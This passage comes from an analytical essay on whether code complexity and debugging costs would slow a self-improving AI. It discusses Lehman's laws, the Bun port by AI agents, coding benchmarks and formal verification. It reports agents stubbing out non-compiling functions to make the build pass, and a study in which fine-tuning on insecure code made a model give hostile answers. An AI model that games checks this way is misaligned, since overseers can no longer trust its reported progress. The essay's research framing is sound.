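The system grew by only about 200 modules per release over the same period. The curves therefore imply that for each module they added, programmers handled about 1.5 at the fifth release and about 17 at the twenty-first. The pace stayed at around eleven modules a day, with no visible effect from better tools, new methods or changes in staffing.

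Belady and Lehman called their measure of complexity "clearly inadequate", and I think they were right. A release may involve many modules because each change forces others, or because the programmers planned many new features. I put more weight on the three releases that added over 400 modules each, all of which went badly. One needed an unplanned clean-up release afterwards. The other two ran late and performed disappointingly, and OS/360 split into at least two separate systems with the last one.

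Still, OS/360's growth slowed without stopping. Its size grew roughly with the logarithm of its age, so each addition took longer than the last, but its size had no upper limit. Brooks was more pessimistic, and expected that sooner or later the fixing "ceases to gain any ground", which corresponds to *r* = 1. The owners would then have to redesign the system from scratch, which is expensive but would let them make progress again.

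Lehman generalized from OS/360 to "laws of software evolution". *The Evolution of the Laws of Software Evolution* (Herraiz, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2013) recounts how they grew from three in 1974 to eight in 1996. The laws apply to programs that deal with people or the outside world, not to programs with a fixed specification, such as one that sorts a list. Under one law, people must keep adapting these programs or they become less satisfactory. Under another, their functions must keep growing. The law of increasing complexity is that changes make a program more complex and harder to change unless somebody works to prevent it. The law of declining quality is that a program will seem worse to its users over time unless somebody works to prevent that too.

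Later research supported the laws about change and growth much better than the law about complexity. Herraiz and colleagues list nine studies of open-source programs. All nine found that the programs kept changing and growing, but only one, a qualitative review, fully upheld the law of increasing complexity. *Towards a better understanding of software evolution* covers nine projects with 705 releases and a combined 108 years of history, and it also found that only continuing change and continuing growth held for every program. The results for the other six laws varied between programs or depended on how the researchers measured them.

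Lehman's laws predicted that complexity would slow a program's growth, but researchers found in 2000 that the core of Linux, the best-known open-source operating system, was growing at an increasing rate. A study ten years later found that growth had become steady after the project changed how it made releases. The average complexity of a function in Linux was falling because programmers kept adding small, simple functions, which can lower the average without improving the worst parts of the program. Lehman dismissed the first Linux result as an anomaly and objected that the researchers had counted lines of code instead of modules, though his laws do not specify what to count.

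Most of these studies are weaker evidence against the second premise than they appear. Several measured only size over time and inferred from rapid growth that complexity was not hindering development. But a popular project attracts more programmers, so it can grow faster even while each change takes more effort. The law of increasing complexity is also hard to refute because it exempts programs that somebody keeps tidy, so a fall in complexity could mean either that the law is wrong or that somebody did the tidying. Testing the second premise requires measuring faults or effort per change as the same program grows.

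The studies are evidence against the idea that complexity must eventually stop a program from growing. Linux grew for many years without reaching such a point. A 1988 doctoral thesis by Pirzada also suggests that decay depends on how people work. He compared versions of the operating system UNIX and found that growth slowed in the commercial ones, as Lehman predicted, while the ones from universities and research laboratories grew rapidly. He blamed commercial pressure for the difference. Lanier asked whether software is unwieldy because of its makers or because of something intrinsic, and Pirzada's finding is some evidence that the makers are the cause.

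### Changing anything changes everything

All of this evidence comes from programs that people wrote line by line. Machine learning has its own coupling problem, which D. Sculley and colleagues at Google described in *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (2015). "Technical debt" is programmers' term for the extra work that a shortcut creates later. The paper's best-known principle is "Changing Anything Changes Everything", or CACE.

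Suppose a network predicts whether a customer will repay a loan, using income, age and a hundred other inputs. The weight that training gives each input depends on all the others. If the bank starts to record income differently and retrains the network, the weights on age and everything else may shift too. Sculley and colleagues wrote that changing the choice of training data, the settings of the training procedure or practically anything else can have the same effect. Information hiding is little help, because the network has no interface between the part that deals with income and the part that deals with age.

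In the cascade calculation, every part of the network counts as a neighbor of every other part. Training adjusts all the weights together, so nobody has to make the forced changes by hand, and a cascade through the entire network takes one training run, however many weights it affects. The cascade threshold is therefore a poor guide to neural networks. The repair calculation still applies, because training that corrects one behavior can spoil another, and the spoiled behavior could be anywhere.

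In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) trained OpenAI's GPT-4o further on 6,000 examples of code with security holes that the user had not asked for. The new model wrote insecure code, but it also gave hostile or harmful answers about 20% of the time to a selected set of questions unrelated to programming. The original model did not do this. The side effect did not appear when the users in the training examples asked for insecure code for a legitimate reason, such as a computer security class. A small difference in the training data therefore had a large effect on behavior unrelated to code.

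The experiment shows how far a regression can be from the change that caused it, but not how common such regressions are. The researchers trained on bad examples and chose questions that brought out the effect, so the 20% figure does not estimate *r* for ordinary training. Sculley and colleagues do not estimate *r* either, because their paper reports engineering experience rather than measurements of how often changes cause harm.

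Coupling also builds up between a network and the software around it. Sculley and colleagues warned about "correction cascades", in which engineers train a second model to correct the first model's errors, then perhaps a third to correct the second's. Improving the first model can then make the whole system worse, because the later models still correct for errors it no longer makes. The same could happen to an AI with a notes file. If its current network tends to forget things, the scaffold might include an instruction to write everything down. A successor with a better memory would follow that instruction too and fill the file with unnecessary notes. The engineers might conclude that the successor was worse than the old AI, when it only needed a different scaffold.

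## Whether a more capable AI could keep its own code in order

Lehman's law of increasing complexity does not apply to programs that somebody works to keep tidy. Programmers often skip this work because it is dull and its benefits come later, usually to someone else. A capable AI might do it. If it refactored its code after every change, each part would not become connected to more of the others as the program grew, and each repair would cause few new faults. This is the main reply to the objection's second premise.

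In an online debate about self-improvement, one participant argued that even an AI of roughly human intelligence would have far more working memory than a person and could do jobs people find too boring to finish. It could check whether anything still uses each line of a program, find every place that might call a function, and write down why each variable exists. Checks like these would have prevented the regression in the notes file. An AI that looked up all twenty pieces of code that read the list before sorting it would have found that the planner relied on the old order.

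Another participant, a working programmer, doubted that the advantage would be so large. People can already hand boring checks to ordinary software, and by the time an AI reaches human level, programmers will be using every tool that could help the AI. The AI might also be a huge neural network with no better working memory than ours, and so have to keep external notes, as people do.

### Harder problems for better programmers

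The same programmer argued more generally that programming would be an easy job by now if programs had stayed the same size, because every better way to analyze code goes straight into the tools programmers use. Instead, the programmer said, customers ask for larger systems, and about the same share of projects fail as before. The programmer gave no figures, but the argument plausibly explains why decades of better tools have not made software feel manageable.

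People chose to use their better tools to build larger systems. A self-improving AI that made the same choice would keep making about as many mistakes per change, but its abilities would still grow, so the pattern is less worrying than it sounds. The AI could also use some of its skill to tidy its code, if nobody was pressing it for new features.

Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft, argued in 2011 for a "complexity brake": the more scientists learn about intelligence, the harder it becomes to learn more. A summary of the idea in Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* supports it with the number of patents per thousand people, which peaked between 1850 and 1900 and has fallen since. But human brains did not get better in that time, whereas an AI doing research would improve with each round. The brake also concerns understanding, but companies have trained capable networks without understanding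 them very well. The brake may apply better to debugging, since it is hard to repair a fault without knowing its cause.

Robin Hanson has said that engineers got smarter while their tasks got harder. In a post quoted in the Center on Long-Term Risk essay, he also argued that a project could become much better at learning only by improving at hundreds of specific kinds of learning, which is very hard for a small project. Both points suggest that an AI would have a lot of work to do, but they are weaker reasons to expect slow progress if it can run thousands of copies of itself, since it would not be a small project.

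Wirth's law, which the computer scientist Niklaus Wirth wrote about in 1995, is that software gets slower faster than hardware gets faster. Lanier's overnight file indexer is an example. The law mostly reflects what buyers tolerate. Programmers have little reason to trim their code if customers will buy a faster machine, but an AI that has to pay for its own computing time would have good reason to trim its code. Like Lanier's example, the law concerns how fast programs run, not how hard they are to change.

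Brooks made a more careful argument in his essay "No Silver Bullet" (1986). He divided the difficulty of programming into an accidental part, which comes from clumsy tools and languages, and an essential part, which comes from what the program has to do. Even a neatly written tax program has to handle every exemption in the tax law. If accidental difficulties take up half of a programmer's time, removing them all only doubles the programmer's speed. Brooks concluded that no single invention would make programming ten times as productive within a decade.

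Refactoring cannot remove essential complexity, so Brooks's argument limits how simple an AI could make its own code, but not how fast the AI could work. Brooks assumed that a person would do the essential part of the work at a human pace, whereas an AI that thinks faster would speed up that part too.

Brian Kernighan, who co-wrote the standard book on the C language, remarked that debugging a program is twice as hard as writing it. Someone who writes the cleverest code they can is therefore not clever enough to debug it. If an AI always writes code at the limit of its ability, becoming smarter will not help it debug that code. But it can choose to write simpler code, and it can have the code checked by another copy of itself that does not already believe the code is right. Debugging a smarter successor is harder, because the AI may not be able to understand the system it has built.

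None of these arguments settles whether an AI would keep its code in order, because they all extrapolate from people. There is now some evidence from AIs.

### Rewriting Bun

Bun is a program that runs JavaScript outside a web browser and has over 22 million downloads a month. Jarred Sumner wrote the first version in Zig, a language in which programmers must release memory themselves. Bun kept crashing or leaking memory because code released memory too early, twice or never. In Rust, the compiler rejects most programs with the first two faults and adds much of the code that releases memory.

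*Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how AI agents, which edit files and run commands on their own, translated all 535,496 lines of Bun's Zig code into Rust in 11 days in May. Sumner estimates that the job would have taken three engineers about a year. He is not a neutral source, because Anthropic bought Bun in December 2025 and he used an early version of Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5. But the code is public, and he lists many of the mistakes.

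He spent about three hours working out with Claude how each pattern in the Zig code should look in Rust, and had this written up as a guide. Other agents worked out how long each piece of data had to stay in memory and recorded it in a table. He then tried the procedure on three files before running it on all 1,448.

About 50 scripted loops, called workflows, handed tasks to copies of Claude, with up to 64 copies working at once. One copy wrote each piece of code, at least two others reviewed it, and another applied their corrections. The reviewers saw only the change, not the author's reasoning, and were told to assume it was wrong. In one case they noticed that code the compiler had accepted would release memory while another part of Bun was still using it.

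The agents overwrote one another's work within two minutes of starting the full run. Later, when Sumner asked them to make everything compile, they replaced the functions that did not compile with empty ones. He fixed such problems by changing the agents' instructions, and he spent most of the 11 days watching for more.

According to the commit log, agents added about 800,000 lines on the first day, and the finished version added about a million. None of the first draft worked, and one restructuring exposed about 16,000 compiler errors. Most of the remaining ten days went into getting the code to compile, pass its tests and look presentable. If the agents had written the first draft instantly, they would have saved only about a day. Debugging therefore limited the project's speed, as the objection's fourth premise claims, but it took days instead of months.

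This was possible because Bun was unusually easy to check. The old program defined the right behavior, so checking the new one only meant testing whether it did the same thing. Bun's tests were written in TypeScript, so they could run unchanged on the Rust version. One full run on Linux checked about 1.4 million results. Two days after the first full run, the number of test files with failures had fallen from 972 to 23. Sumner made the Rust code Bun's main version once every test passed on all six combinations of operating system and processor, without having deleted or skipped any tests.

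The port was in effect one very large refactoring. The agents also reduced some coupling by splitting a single block of code into about 100 separately compiled parts that could not have circular dependencies. But Sumner told them to keep the old architecture and left most of the redesign for later, so they worked on what Brooks calls accidental difficulties rather than essential ones.

### The faults that appeared afterwards

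By July, the team had found and fixed 19 regressions. Most came from code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently. For example, Zig's version of a safety check runs the code inside it in every build of the program, but Rust's version is removed from the build that users receive. The agents had copied a necessary step into one of these checks, so users' copies of the program skipped the step even though it worked for the developers.

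In another case, an agent left a temporary value of 64 where the old code used 2,048. That cut the number of long file names Bun could store from 8.4 million to 270,272, and some real projects exceeded the new limit. A million checks missed the error, presumably because none used a large enough project.

Sumner also counts 128 bugs in the last Zig version that the Rust version fixes. That is about 0.15 known regressions for each bug removed, slightly below Brooks's range of 0.2 to 0.5. The comparison is rough because some regressions may have gone unnoticed, and the agents changed every line at once instead of making 128 repairs. More faults have surely been found since, but the later release notes do not give a rate for the port. *Bun v1.4.1* (jarred, 2026) lists 202 fixed issues, but the team fixes many issues anyway, and version 1.4 had already fixed more than 2,900 by Bun's own count.

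The database company Prisma had trouble with the old version, which leaked memory and had connections that did not recover after a pause. Prisma tested the Rust version on the same problems and reports that it handled them perfectly. Willison found the names of 563 Rust files inside his copy of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, which confirms that Anthropic was shipping the port to its customers.

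Even so, checking continued after the tests passed. The team ran 11 rounds of security review after merging the code, and nearly eight weeks after the merge, the Rust version of Bun was still available only as a trial release. If Bun had been an AI improving itself, the time before its next improvement would have depended on how much of this caution it thought necessary.

To simplify its own code, an AI may also have to change the design. Every's *Senior Engineer Benchmark* (2026) tests whether AIs can rewrite a document editor's crash-prone live collaboration system from first principles. Two experienced human engineers scored 89 and 96 on the same task. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 33.5, the later Opus 4.8 scored 63, and Fable 5 scored 91. The benchmark covers one rewrite of one program, so the exact scores mean little, but the size of the increase suggests that AIs can redesign software too.

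### Code that agents keep extending

A rewrite is a single large effort to tidy the code. The objection is more about what happens when an AI makes one change after another for some other purpose.

Cursor is a code editor with a built-in AI agent. *Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He, Miller and colleagues, 2025) compared 806 open-source projects that had adopted Cursor between January 2024 and March 2025 with 1,380 similar projects that had not. In the first month, programmers using Cursor added three to five times as many lines of code as expected, but the gain disappeared after two months. Warnings from a program that scans code for likely faults rose by 30% and stayed up, and total code complexity rose by 42%. Most of the increase came from the larger amount of code, but adopting Cursor raised complexity by about 9% even after the researchers accounted for size.

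This looks like the debugging bottleneck, and the researchers found that complexity slowed later work. However, they estimated that complexity would have to rise by about 300% to cancel the gain from Cursor, far more than it did. They thought many programmers had probably become frustrated and stopped using Cursor. The models were also much weaker than current ones, so the study is now mainly evidence about people who produced code faster than they could check it.

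*SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) had agents write 36 programs from scratch and then extend each one several times without human help, for 196 steps in total. One program is a tool for searching code. It starts with Python files and later has to handle five more languages, so an agent that builds Python into every function will have to rewrite a lot. The agents see a description of each new feature but not the tests, and they start every step with only the code they wrote before.

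The researchers measured "erosion", the share of a program's complexity that sits in functions with more than ten separate paths through them. A function's complexity is roughly its number of paths multiplied by the square root of its length. Erosion rose in 77% of the runs. In one run, Opus 4.7 expanded a program's main function from 38 lines to 240 over eight steps by pasting in nearly identical code for each new option.

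None of the 15 models finished any of the 36 programs without a failure along the way. The best, GPT-5.5, passed all the old and new tests at 14.8% of the steps. Average erosion was 0.68, compared with 0.34 in 473 programs from public repositories. Erosion also grew about five times as fast per step as it did per sampled change in those repositories, but that comparison is biased against the agents because each of their steps adds a whole feature to a small, new program, while a typical change to a mature program barely affects the average.

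The researchers then told some agents to avoid bloated code. This cut erosion in GPT-5.5's code from 0.49 to 0.21, well below the human average, but the model's success rate fell from 14.8% to 9.2%. Across the models tested, code still got worse at each step. So agents can write tidier code when asked, but over a few steps, at least, that code was no more likely to work.

### Results from newer models

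Snorkel AI's *SlopCode Bench* page lists results for several models that came out after the original experiment. "All tests" is the share of steps at which the code passed every test, including those from earlier steps. "New tests only" excludes the earlier tests.

| Model | All tests | New tests only | Erosion | Cost per step |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Opus 4.7 | 8.2% | 20.9% | 0.76 | $2.17 |
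| GPT-5.5 | 14.8% | 28.1% | 0.49 | $1.51 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 14.3% | 32.1% | 0.66 | $3.84 |
| Fable 5.1 | 13.3% | 27.6% | 0.47 | $7.91 |
| Opus 5.5 | 12.8% | 27.6% | 0.50 | $4.17 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 16.3% | 31.6% | 0.56 | $3.87 |

The two older models ran at a lower effort setting than the other four. Anthropic's models have improved since Opus 4.7. But GPT-6 Astra, which had the best result on the page, passed every test at only three more of the 196 steps than GPT-5.5 did, and its code was slightly more eroded. For each of the six models, at least 45% of the steps that passed their new tests failed an earlier test. The improvement is surprisingly small for models that did so much better on other tasks in the same months.

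Part of the explanation may be that working code and well-designed code are different goals. *Claude Fable 5 takes top spot on Senior SWE-Bench* (Ehrenberg, 2026) reports four models' scores on tasks that measure both. GPT-5.5 wrote working code for 56.8% of the tasks, but for only 15.9% did the code also meet standards of design and taste. Fable 5 wrote working code for fewer tasks, 46.5%, but met the higher standard on 29.1% of all tasks. Companies could presumably train models to write better-designed code, so the untidy code that models write today is weak evidence about what a self-improving AI would do if untidy code were slowing it down.

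### Messy code or hidden faults

Untidy code matters to the objection only if it makes later changes harder or more likely to fail. *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?* (2026) tested this on four benchmarks with four models. Agents more often did worse at the next task when they built on an AI's code than when they built on a person's. But standard measures of code quality explained little of the difference. The clearest sign of trouble was that the AI's code behaved slightly differently from the human version.

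A newer experiment separates the two explanations. Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?*, took 100 sequences of three real changes from 50 Python programs. Agents made the second and third changes twice, once starting from the human developers' code and once from the code they had written themselves in the earlier steps. The task, the agent and the tests were the same both times, so any difference came from the starting code. The experiment produced 1,996 such pairs of attempts, using five coding systems and two models.

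Agents succeeded 5.6 percentage points less often when they started from their own code than when they started from human code. When the tests for earlier changes also had to pass, the gap was 14 points. In two-thirds of the cases, the agents' starting code already failed an earlier test, and those faults almost never went away. Only 1.9% of the changes built on faulty code ended with every test passing. But when the agents' code passed all the earlier tests and didn't already complete the next task, they did about as well as with human code, or slightly better.

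So the agents' code was no harder to build on, apart from the faults already in it. This counts against the version of the second premise in which growing complexity makes each change harder, and it fits the poor results of the tidier code in SlopCodeBench. However, a typical program in the experiment had fewer than 2,000 lines, and a typical change affected 17 lines. Three changes that small are too few for much complexity to build up, and in OS/360 the trouble took years to develop.

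The faults lasted because the agents could not see them. The researchers hid the tests and did not ask anyone to repair earlier mistakes. In Sumner's project, every failing test went on a list and a copy of Claude was assigned to fix it. This difference in setup probably explains more of the contrast between Bun and the benchmarks than any difference in how well the models write code.

### What happens to the fault rate

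None of these experiments measures *r*, the average number of new faults per repair, but they do narrow it down somewhat. While the agents were fixing Bun, builds that had passed on one operating system sometimes failed again a few hours later. Some of these failures may have come from unreliable tests, but others were probably new faults, so *r* was probably above zero. It must also have been well below one, because the list of failing test files shrank from 972 to 23 in two days and then to zero.

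The figures from Pan and colleagues are worse, with two-thirds of the starting programs faulty. If every change had the same independent chance of leaving some test failing, that chance would have to be about 54% to produce this result. Many of those failures were features that the agent never got working, not damage to something else, so the 54% is not an estimate of *r*. But an AI that left a hidden fault after half of its changes would soon have many hidden faults, whatever the value of *r*.

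Better models should make fewer mistakes per change. Whether *r* falls also depends on the program, because *r* rises with the number of changes an average repair requires. If a model makes half as many mistakes per change but works on a program so tangled that each repair takes twice as many changes, *r* stays the same. The forum programmer could therefore be right that better tools never make the job easier, even though programmers get much more done.

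An AI would have to let its program become very tangled before *r* reached one, and it would have plenty of warning because repairs would take longer and longer. At some point, refactoring would clearly be the fastest way to make progress. Bun is evidence that an AI with good tests can already do a very large refactoring in days. Tangled code therefore looks unlikely to halt an AI's self-improvement, at least for the parts of the AI that are ordinary code.

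A slowdown is more plausible, because most improvements are not refactorings. Bun's agents could compare the new program with an old one that already did the right thing. An AI that gives itself a better memory has no earlier version with that memory to compare against, so it has to find another way to tell whether the change worked.

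## Proving that a modification is safe

An AI that has no earlier version to compare against could try to prove that a change works. A proof can cover every possible input, while a test covers only the inputs that somebody thought to try, which is how more than a million checks missed Bun's limit on long file names. If an AI proved each change correct before installing it, it would not have to wait for faults to show up.

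### The Gödel machine

The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed the strictest design of this kind in *Gödel Machines* (2003). His machine may rewrite any part of its own code, including the part that looks for proofs, but only after it has proved that the rewrite is useful.

The machine starts with two programs that share its computing time. One deals with the outside world and can be any ordinary learning program. The other is a proof searcher, which begins with a list of axioms, meaning statements that it accepts without proof. They describe:

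- how each instruction changes the contents of the machine's memory
- which inputs count as rewards, and what each action costs
- whatever its makers know about the environment
- the usual rules of arithmetic and probability
- the software the machine starts with
- the utility function, a formula for the machine's overall goal.

A typical utility function is the total reward the machine can expect between now and the end of its life at time *T*:

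*u* = E[*r*(now) + … + *r*(*T*)].

The searcher then tries out short programs called proof techniques. Each one writes a proof line by line and can also propose a rewrite. It can add a line only through a few fixed instructions, such as one that copies an axiom and one that applies a rule of logic to two earlier lines. This makes it impossible to write an invalid step. Another instruction checks whether the latest line has the form

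*u*(switch to the rewrite now) > *u*(keep the current program and go on searching).

If it does, the machine runs the rewrite.

The right-hand side includes every better rewrite the machine might find later, so it never accepts a small gain that would prevent a larger one. The comparison also covers the effects on later rewrites. A change that made the machine faster now but unable to evaluate later changes would lower its expected reward, and the machine could not prove otherwise. If the axioms are true, every rewrite is an improvement by the machine's own measure.

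Nobody has built a practical version, partly because the search for a proof can take too long. Schmidhuber's initial searcher gives less time to longer proof techniques. If there are *K* possible instructions, and the right technique is ℓ instructions long and takes *f* steps to run, finding it can take around *f* × *K*^ℓ steps. Schmidhuber proves that this is the best possible order of growth, because *K*^ℓ stays the same as the problems get harder. But with 10 instructions and a technique 30 instructions long, *K*^ℓ is 10³⁰. A computer that performed 10¹⁸ steps a second would need more than 30,000 years, even if *f* were 1. The machine may replace its searcher with a faster one, but it must first use the original searcher to find a proof that justifies the change.

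The axioms about the environment are probably a harder problem than the search for proofs, because a modern AI could guess promising proofs instead of trying them almost blindly. To prove that a new memory algorithm will raise its expected reward, the Gödel machine needs axioms about the jobs people will give it. Schmidhuber answers correctly that axioms about probability can handle uncertainty, but somebody still has to choose the probabilities, and a proof based on bad ones is of little use. His case is stronger for small changes. Proving that doubling a subroutine's speed is worthwhile may be easy, because the machine only has to show which option is better, not by how much. Later programs named after the Gödel machine use tests instead of proofs.

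### Rice's theorem

Schmidhuber was often asked whether mathematics rules out this kind of checking. People usually have in mind Rice's theorem, which Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953. By this theorem, if a property concerns what programs compute, and some programs have it while others lack it, then no algorithm can correctly determine for every program whether it has that property.

No algorithm can correctly determine, for every program, whether it sorts lists. For any program A, one can write a program B that first runs A, ignores the result, and then sorts a list. B sorts lists if and only if A eventually finishes. A perfect checker for sorting programs could therefore determine whether any given program finishes, but Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do that.

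But an AI that wants to sort a list has no reason to write B. It can stick to programs that are easy to check, such as ones in which every loop has a fixed maximum number of rounds. It can also write a proof along with each program, and discard any program for which it can't find one. Schmidhuber's machine does this by ignoring improvements that it cannot prove useful. He adds that Rice's theorem is about infinitely many possible inputs, whereas a real machine will encounter a limited number of events in its lifetime.

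An AI that accepts only the changes it can prove safe will reject some good ones. If it rejects half of them, each improvement takes twice as long to find. Rice's theorem does not determine how many good changes are lost, so it cannot show that checking would be slow, let alone that self-improvement is impossible.

### The Löbian obstacle

Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff described a more awkward limit in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle* (2013). Suppose an AI takes an action only if it can prove the action safe, and it tries to build a successor with the same rule and axioms. The successor will meet situations that the AI cannot foresee, so the AI has to prove that anything the successor does will be safe.

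The natural argument is that the successor acts only on what it has proved, and whatever it has proved is true. The trouble is in the second half. Write *T* for the axioms, *T* ⊢ *P* for "*P* has a proof from *T*", and □*P* for the same claim written as a statement inside *T*. Löb's theorem, which Martin Löb published in 1955, is:

if *T* ⊢ (□*P* → *P*), then *T* ⊢ *P*.

In words, if you can prove from *T* that "if *P* has a proof, then *P* is true", you can also prove *P* itself.

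The proof uses a sentence ψ that refers to itself. Logicians can construct ψ so that it is equivalent to "if ψ has a proof, then *P*".

1. Suppose ψ has a proof. Then "if ψ has a proof, then *P*" has one too. The fact that ψ has a proof is also provable, since anyone can check the proof. Together these give a proof of *P*. All of this reasoning works inside *T*, so *T* ⊢ (□ψ → □*P*).
2. The theorem assumes *T* ⊢ (□*P* → *P*). Combining the two gives *T* ⊢ (□ψ → *P*).
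3. But that is ψ, so ψ has a proof. Hence *T* ⊢ □ψ, and step 2 gives *T* ⊢ *P*.

Now let *P* be "this action is safe". To trust its successor in general, the AI would have to prove □*P* → *P* for every action the successor might consider. By Löb's theorem, it could then prove that all those actions are safe, including deleting all its backups. If its axioms are sound, it can't prove that an unsafe action is safe. It can therefore trust the successor only on actions that it could already prove safe itself, and it would have to find those proofs one at a time, which defeats the purpose of having a successor.

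The AI can trust a successor that uses weaker axioms. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) explains that an agent can prove its successor's axioms consistent only if they are weaker than its own. An AI could add to *T* the assumption that everything provable from *T* is true, and then approve a successor that uses *T* alone. That successor lacks the extra assumption, so it cannot approve another one like itself. An AI that began with a hundred such assumptions, each covering the axioms before it, could approve a hundred generations, but the last generation could not approve a successor.

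Researchers have proposed several ways around this, none of them complete. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) suggests a successor that only proves theorems, while the original AI does the acting. An AI that modifies itself could apply this idea by keeping its axioms and proof checker fixed and improving only the much larger part that finds proofs. It wouldn't need to trust that part, because the checker would reject any bad proof.

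*Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) shows that most standard logics of knowledge and belief run into the same obstacle, and offers two new ones that avoid it. Payor (2025), in *Working through a small tiling result*, suggests that an agent should prove that safety proofs will exist in the future, instead of proving safety directly. The agent then never has to infer "the action is safe" from "a proof exists". People who rely on the agent must take that step, by believing its axioms, but mathematicians do this all the time. Payor claims only that basic cases seem to work. *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes a harder version of the problem, in which the successor has to be more intelligent than its maker and still trustworthy.

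The obstacle affects only an AI that requires proof. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* points out that recent progress in AI has come from statistical learning rather than logic, and an AI that accepts strong evidence can approve a successor much as an engineer approves a bridge. The obstacle is therefore a poor reason to expect slow self-improvement. Without proof, though, small risks can add up over a long chain of changes. If each of 1,000 modifications has an independent 0.1% chance of doing serious harm that nobody notices, the chance that at least one does is about 63%.

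### What a proof costs

The best-known proof about real software concerns seL4, a small operating-system kernel. A kernel is the part of an operating system that controls which programs may use the memory and the processor, so a fault there can crash the whole system. In 2009 a team in Australia finished a proof that seL4's code does what its specification requires in every situation. The proof assumes that the hardware, the compiler and a small amount of unverified code work correctly.

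According to Trustworthy Systems' *Proof Statistics*, the kernel has 8,700 lines of C, of which the proof covers 7,500. The proof has 200,000 lines, or about 27 for every line of verified code. People wrote it by hand, and the program Isabelle checked it. Designing and writing the kernel took about 2.2 person-years, and proving it correct took about 20. The whole project, including research and new tools, took about 25 person-years, and the team thinks it could do the same again in less than 10.

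Testing and early use had revealed 16 bugs in the C code, and the verification revealed another 144. But at the same effort per line, a proof for a program as large as the old version of Bun would take about 1,400 person-years.

For a self-improving AI, the effort of changing verified code matters even more. The seL4 team once added a simple function that combined several existing operations. It took a day to design and write, and less than a week to prove correct. Another change, to the way programs reply to messages, affected less than 5% of the code. But it broke assumptions that proofs about other parts of the kernel relied on, and repairing those proofs took about a person-year, or 17% of the original proof effort. Proofs can therefore be coupled, just as code can. However, the checker rejects a broken proof at once, whereas broken code that is untested may go unnoticed for months.

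### Proofs written by AI

These were the costs of human labor, and AI has already reduced them. In *Towards Real-World Industrial-Scale Verification*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model on existing seL4 proofs, excluding those they planned to test it on. Given a theorem and the relevant definitions and earlier results, the model wrote an acceptable proof for 51.67% of 660 important seL4 theorems. GPT-4 had achieved the previous best, 27.06%, on a different set of 340.

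AI might still have saved less than half of the 20 person-years. The theorems that the model failed to prove may well be the ones that took people longest, and people had already decided which theorems to prove and in what order, which was a large part of the work. However, the model is tiny by current standards, with only 7 billion weights.

Other researchers have asked AIs to write a program and its proof together. *A benchmark for vericoding* (2025) gave language models formal specifications in Dafny, a programming language with an automatic verifier; Verus, a verifier for Rust; and Lean, a language in which the author writes out a proof and a small program checks it. The success rates were 82.2% in Dafny, 44.2% in Verus and 26.8% in Lean. The researchers thought Lean came last mostly because the models' training in it had focused on mathematics rather than programs.

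DafnyBench is an easier test in which a model must restore deleted hints that help the Dafny verifier check a program. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) reports that the best success rate rose from about 68% to 89%, and that about 96% of the programs were solved by at least one model. But the hints concern small pieces of code and the specification is already provided, so the benchmark does not test whether a model can repair a faulty specification or build a proof across a large project. The best models in these results date from 2025, so current ones would probably do better on all three systems.

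On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published mathematical results from an unreleased model, which it announced in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that the model produced 722 manuscripts, in 372 families of related results, from roughly 4,000 problems. The average result took about as much computing as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro. Many of the proofs come with versions in Lean. OpenAI warns that some of the proofs without Lean versions may contain errors, and outsiders have not yet verified the claims.

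If the Lean proofs hold up, a company can now get formal proofs of new research results in far less time than people usually need. It is less clear whether the same holds for large programs. A proof about a kernel contains fewer deep ideas than a research paper but thousands of small dependencies, and OpenAI's release includes no program of that kind. Still, proofs suit AI unusually well, because a model can make a thousand attempts and the checker will pick out a correct one without anybody reading the rest. I would therefore not put much weight on the person-years that seL4 took when estimating how much work verified code will take an AI.

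### Deciding what to prove

A proof that is easy to produce is useful only if it proves the right thing. Suppose an AI's specification for a sorting program requires only that the output be in order. A program that always returns an empty list satisfies it, and the proof is trivial. The specification also has to require that the output contain the same items as the input. *Verified but Vacuous* (2026) is about failures like this in verified code that language models write.

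Careful people make such mistakes too. While proving that a detailed design of seL4 matched the specification, the team changed the specification about 300 times and the design about 200 times. About half of these changes involved bugs in the algorithms or the design, and the rest made the proof easier. The finished proof shows that the code matches the specification, but it can't show that the specification describes what users want.

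Some improvements are easy to specify. For a refactoring like Bun's, the AI only has to prove that the new program always gives the same output as the old one. If it also proves that the new program takes fewer steps, the new program is guaranteed to be faster. For a new notes file, the AI could prove that the file never loses a note and always returns the newest one first.

"More intelligent" has no such formal statement. An AI with a better memory should remember what will turn out to matter, and nobody can write down in advance what that is. A Gödel machine doesn't need a definition of intelligence because it is given a utility function, but its makers then have to write everything they want from it as a formula. If they leave something out, the machine may adopt a rewrite that it has proved useful but that makes it worse at what they left out.

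Size also makes it hard to prove things about a neural network. Researchers usually try to prove local robustness, which means that no change below a certain size to a particular input, such as a photograph of a dog, makes the network call it something else. In 2017 researchers at Stanford proved several properties of experimental networks for avoiding collisions between aircraft. One was that a network would not recommend a sharp turn when the other aircraft was far away. Each network had 300 neurons, the small units that do its arithmetic. Each neuron either outputs zero or passes its input on unchanged, which gives up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations, so the method had to rule out huge numbers of them without checking each one.

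Later tools have proved local robustness for image classifiers with millions of weights, and in favorable cases more than a hundred million. Most calculate upper and lower limits for every neuron's output. These limits tend to get looser with each layer, so for a large network the tools often can't reach an answer unless the allowed change to the image is very small. A large language model may have thousands of times as many weights, and proving local robustness would tell us little about its intelligence anyway.

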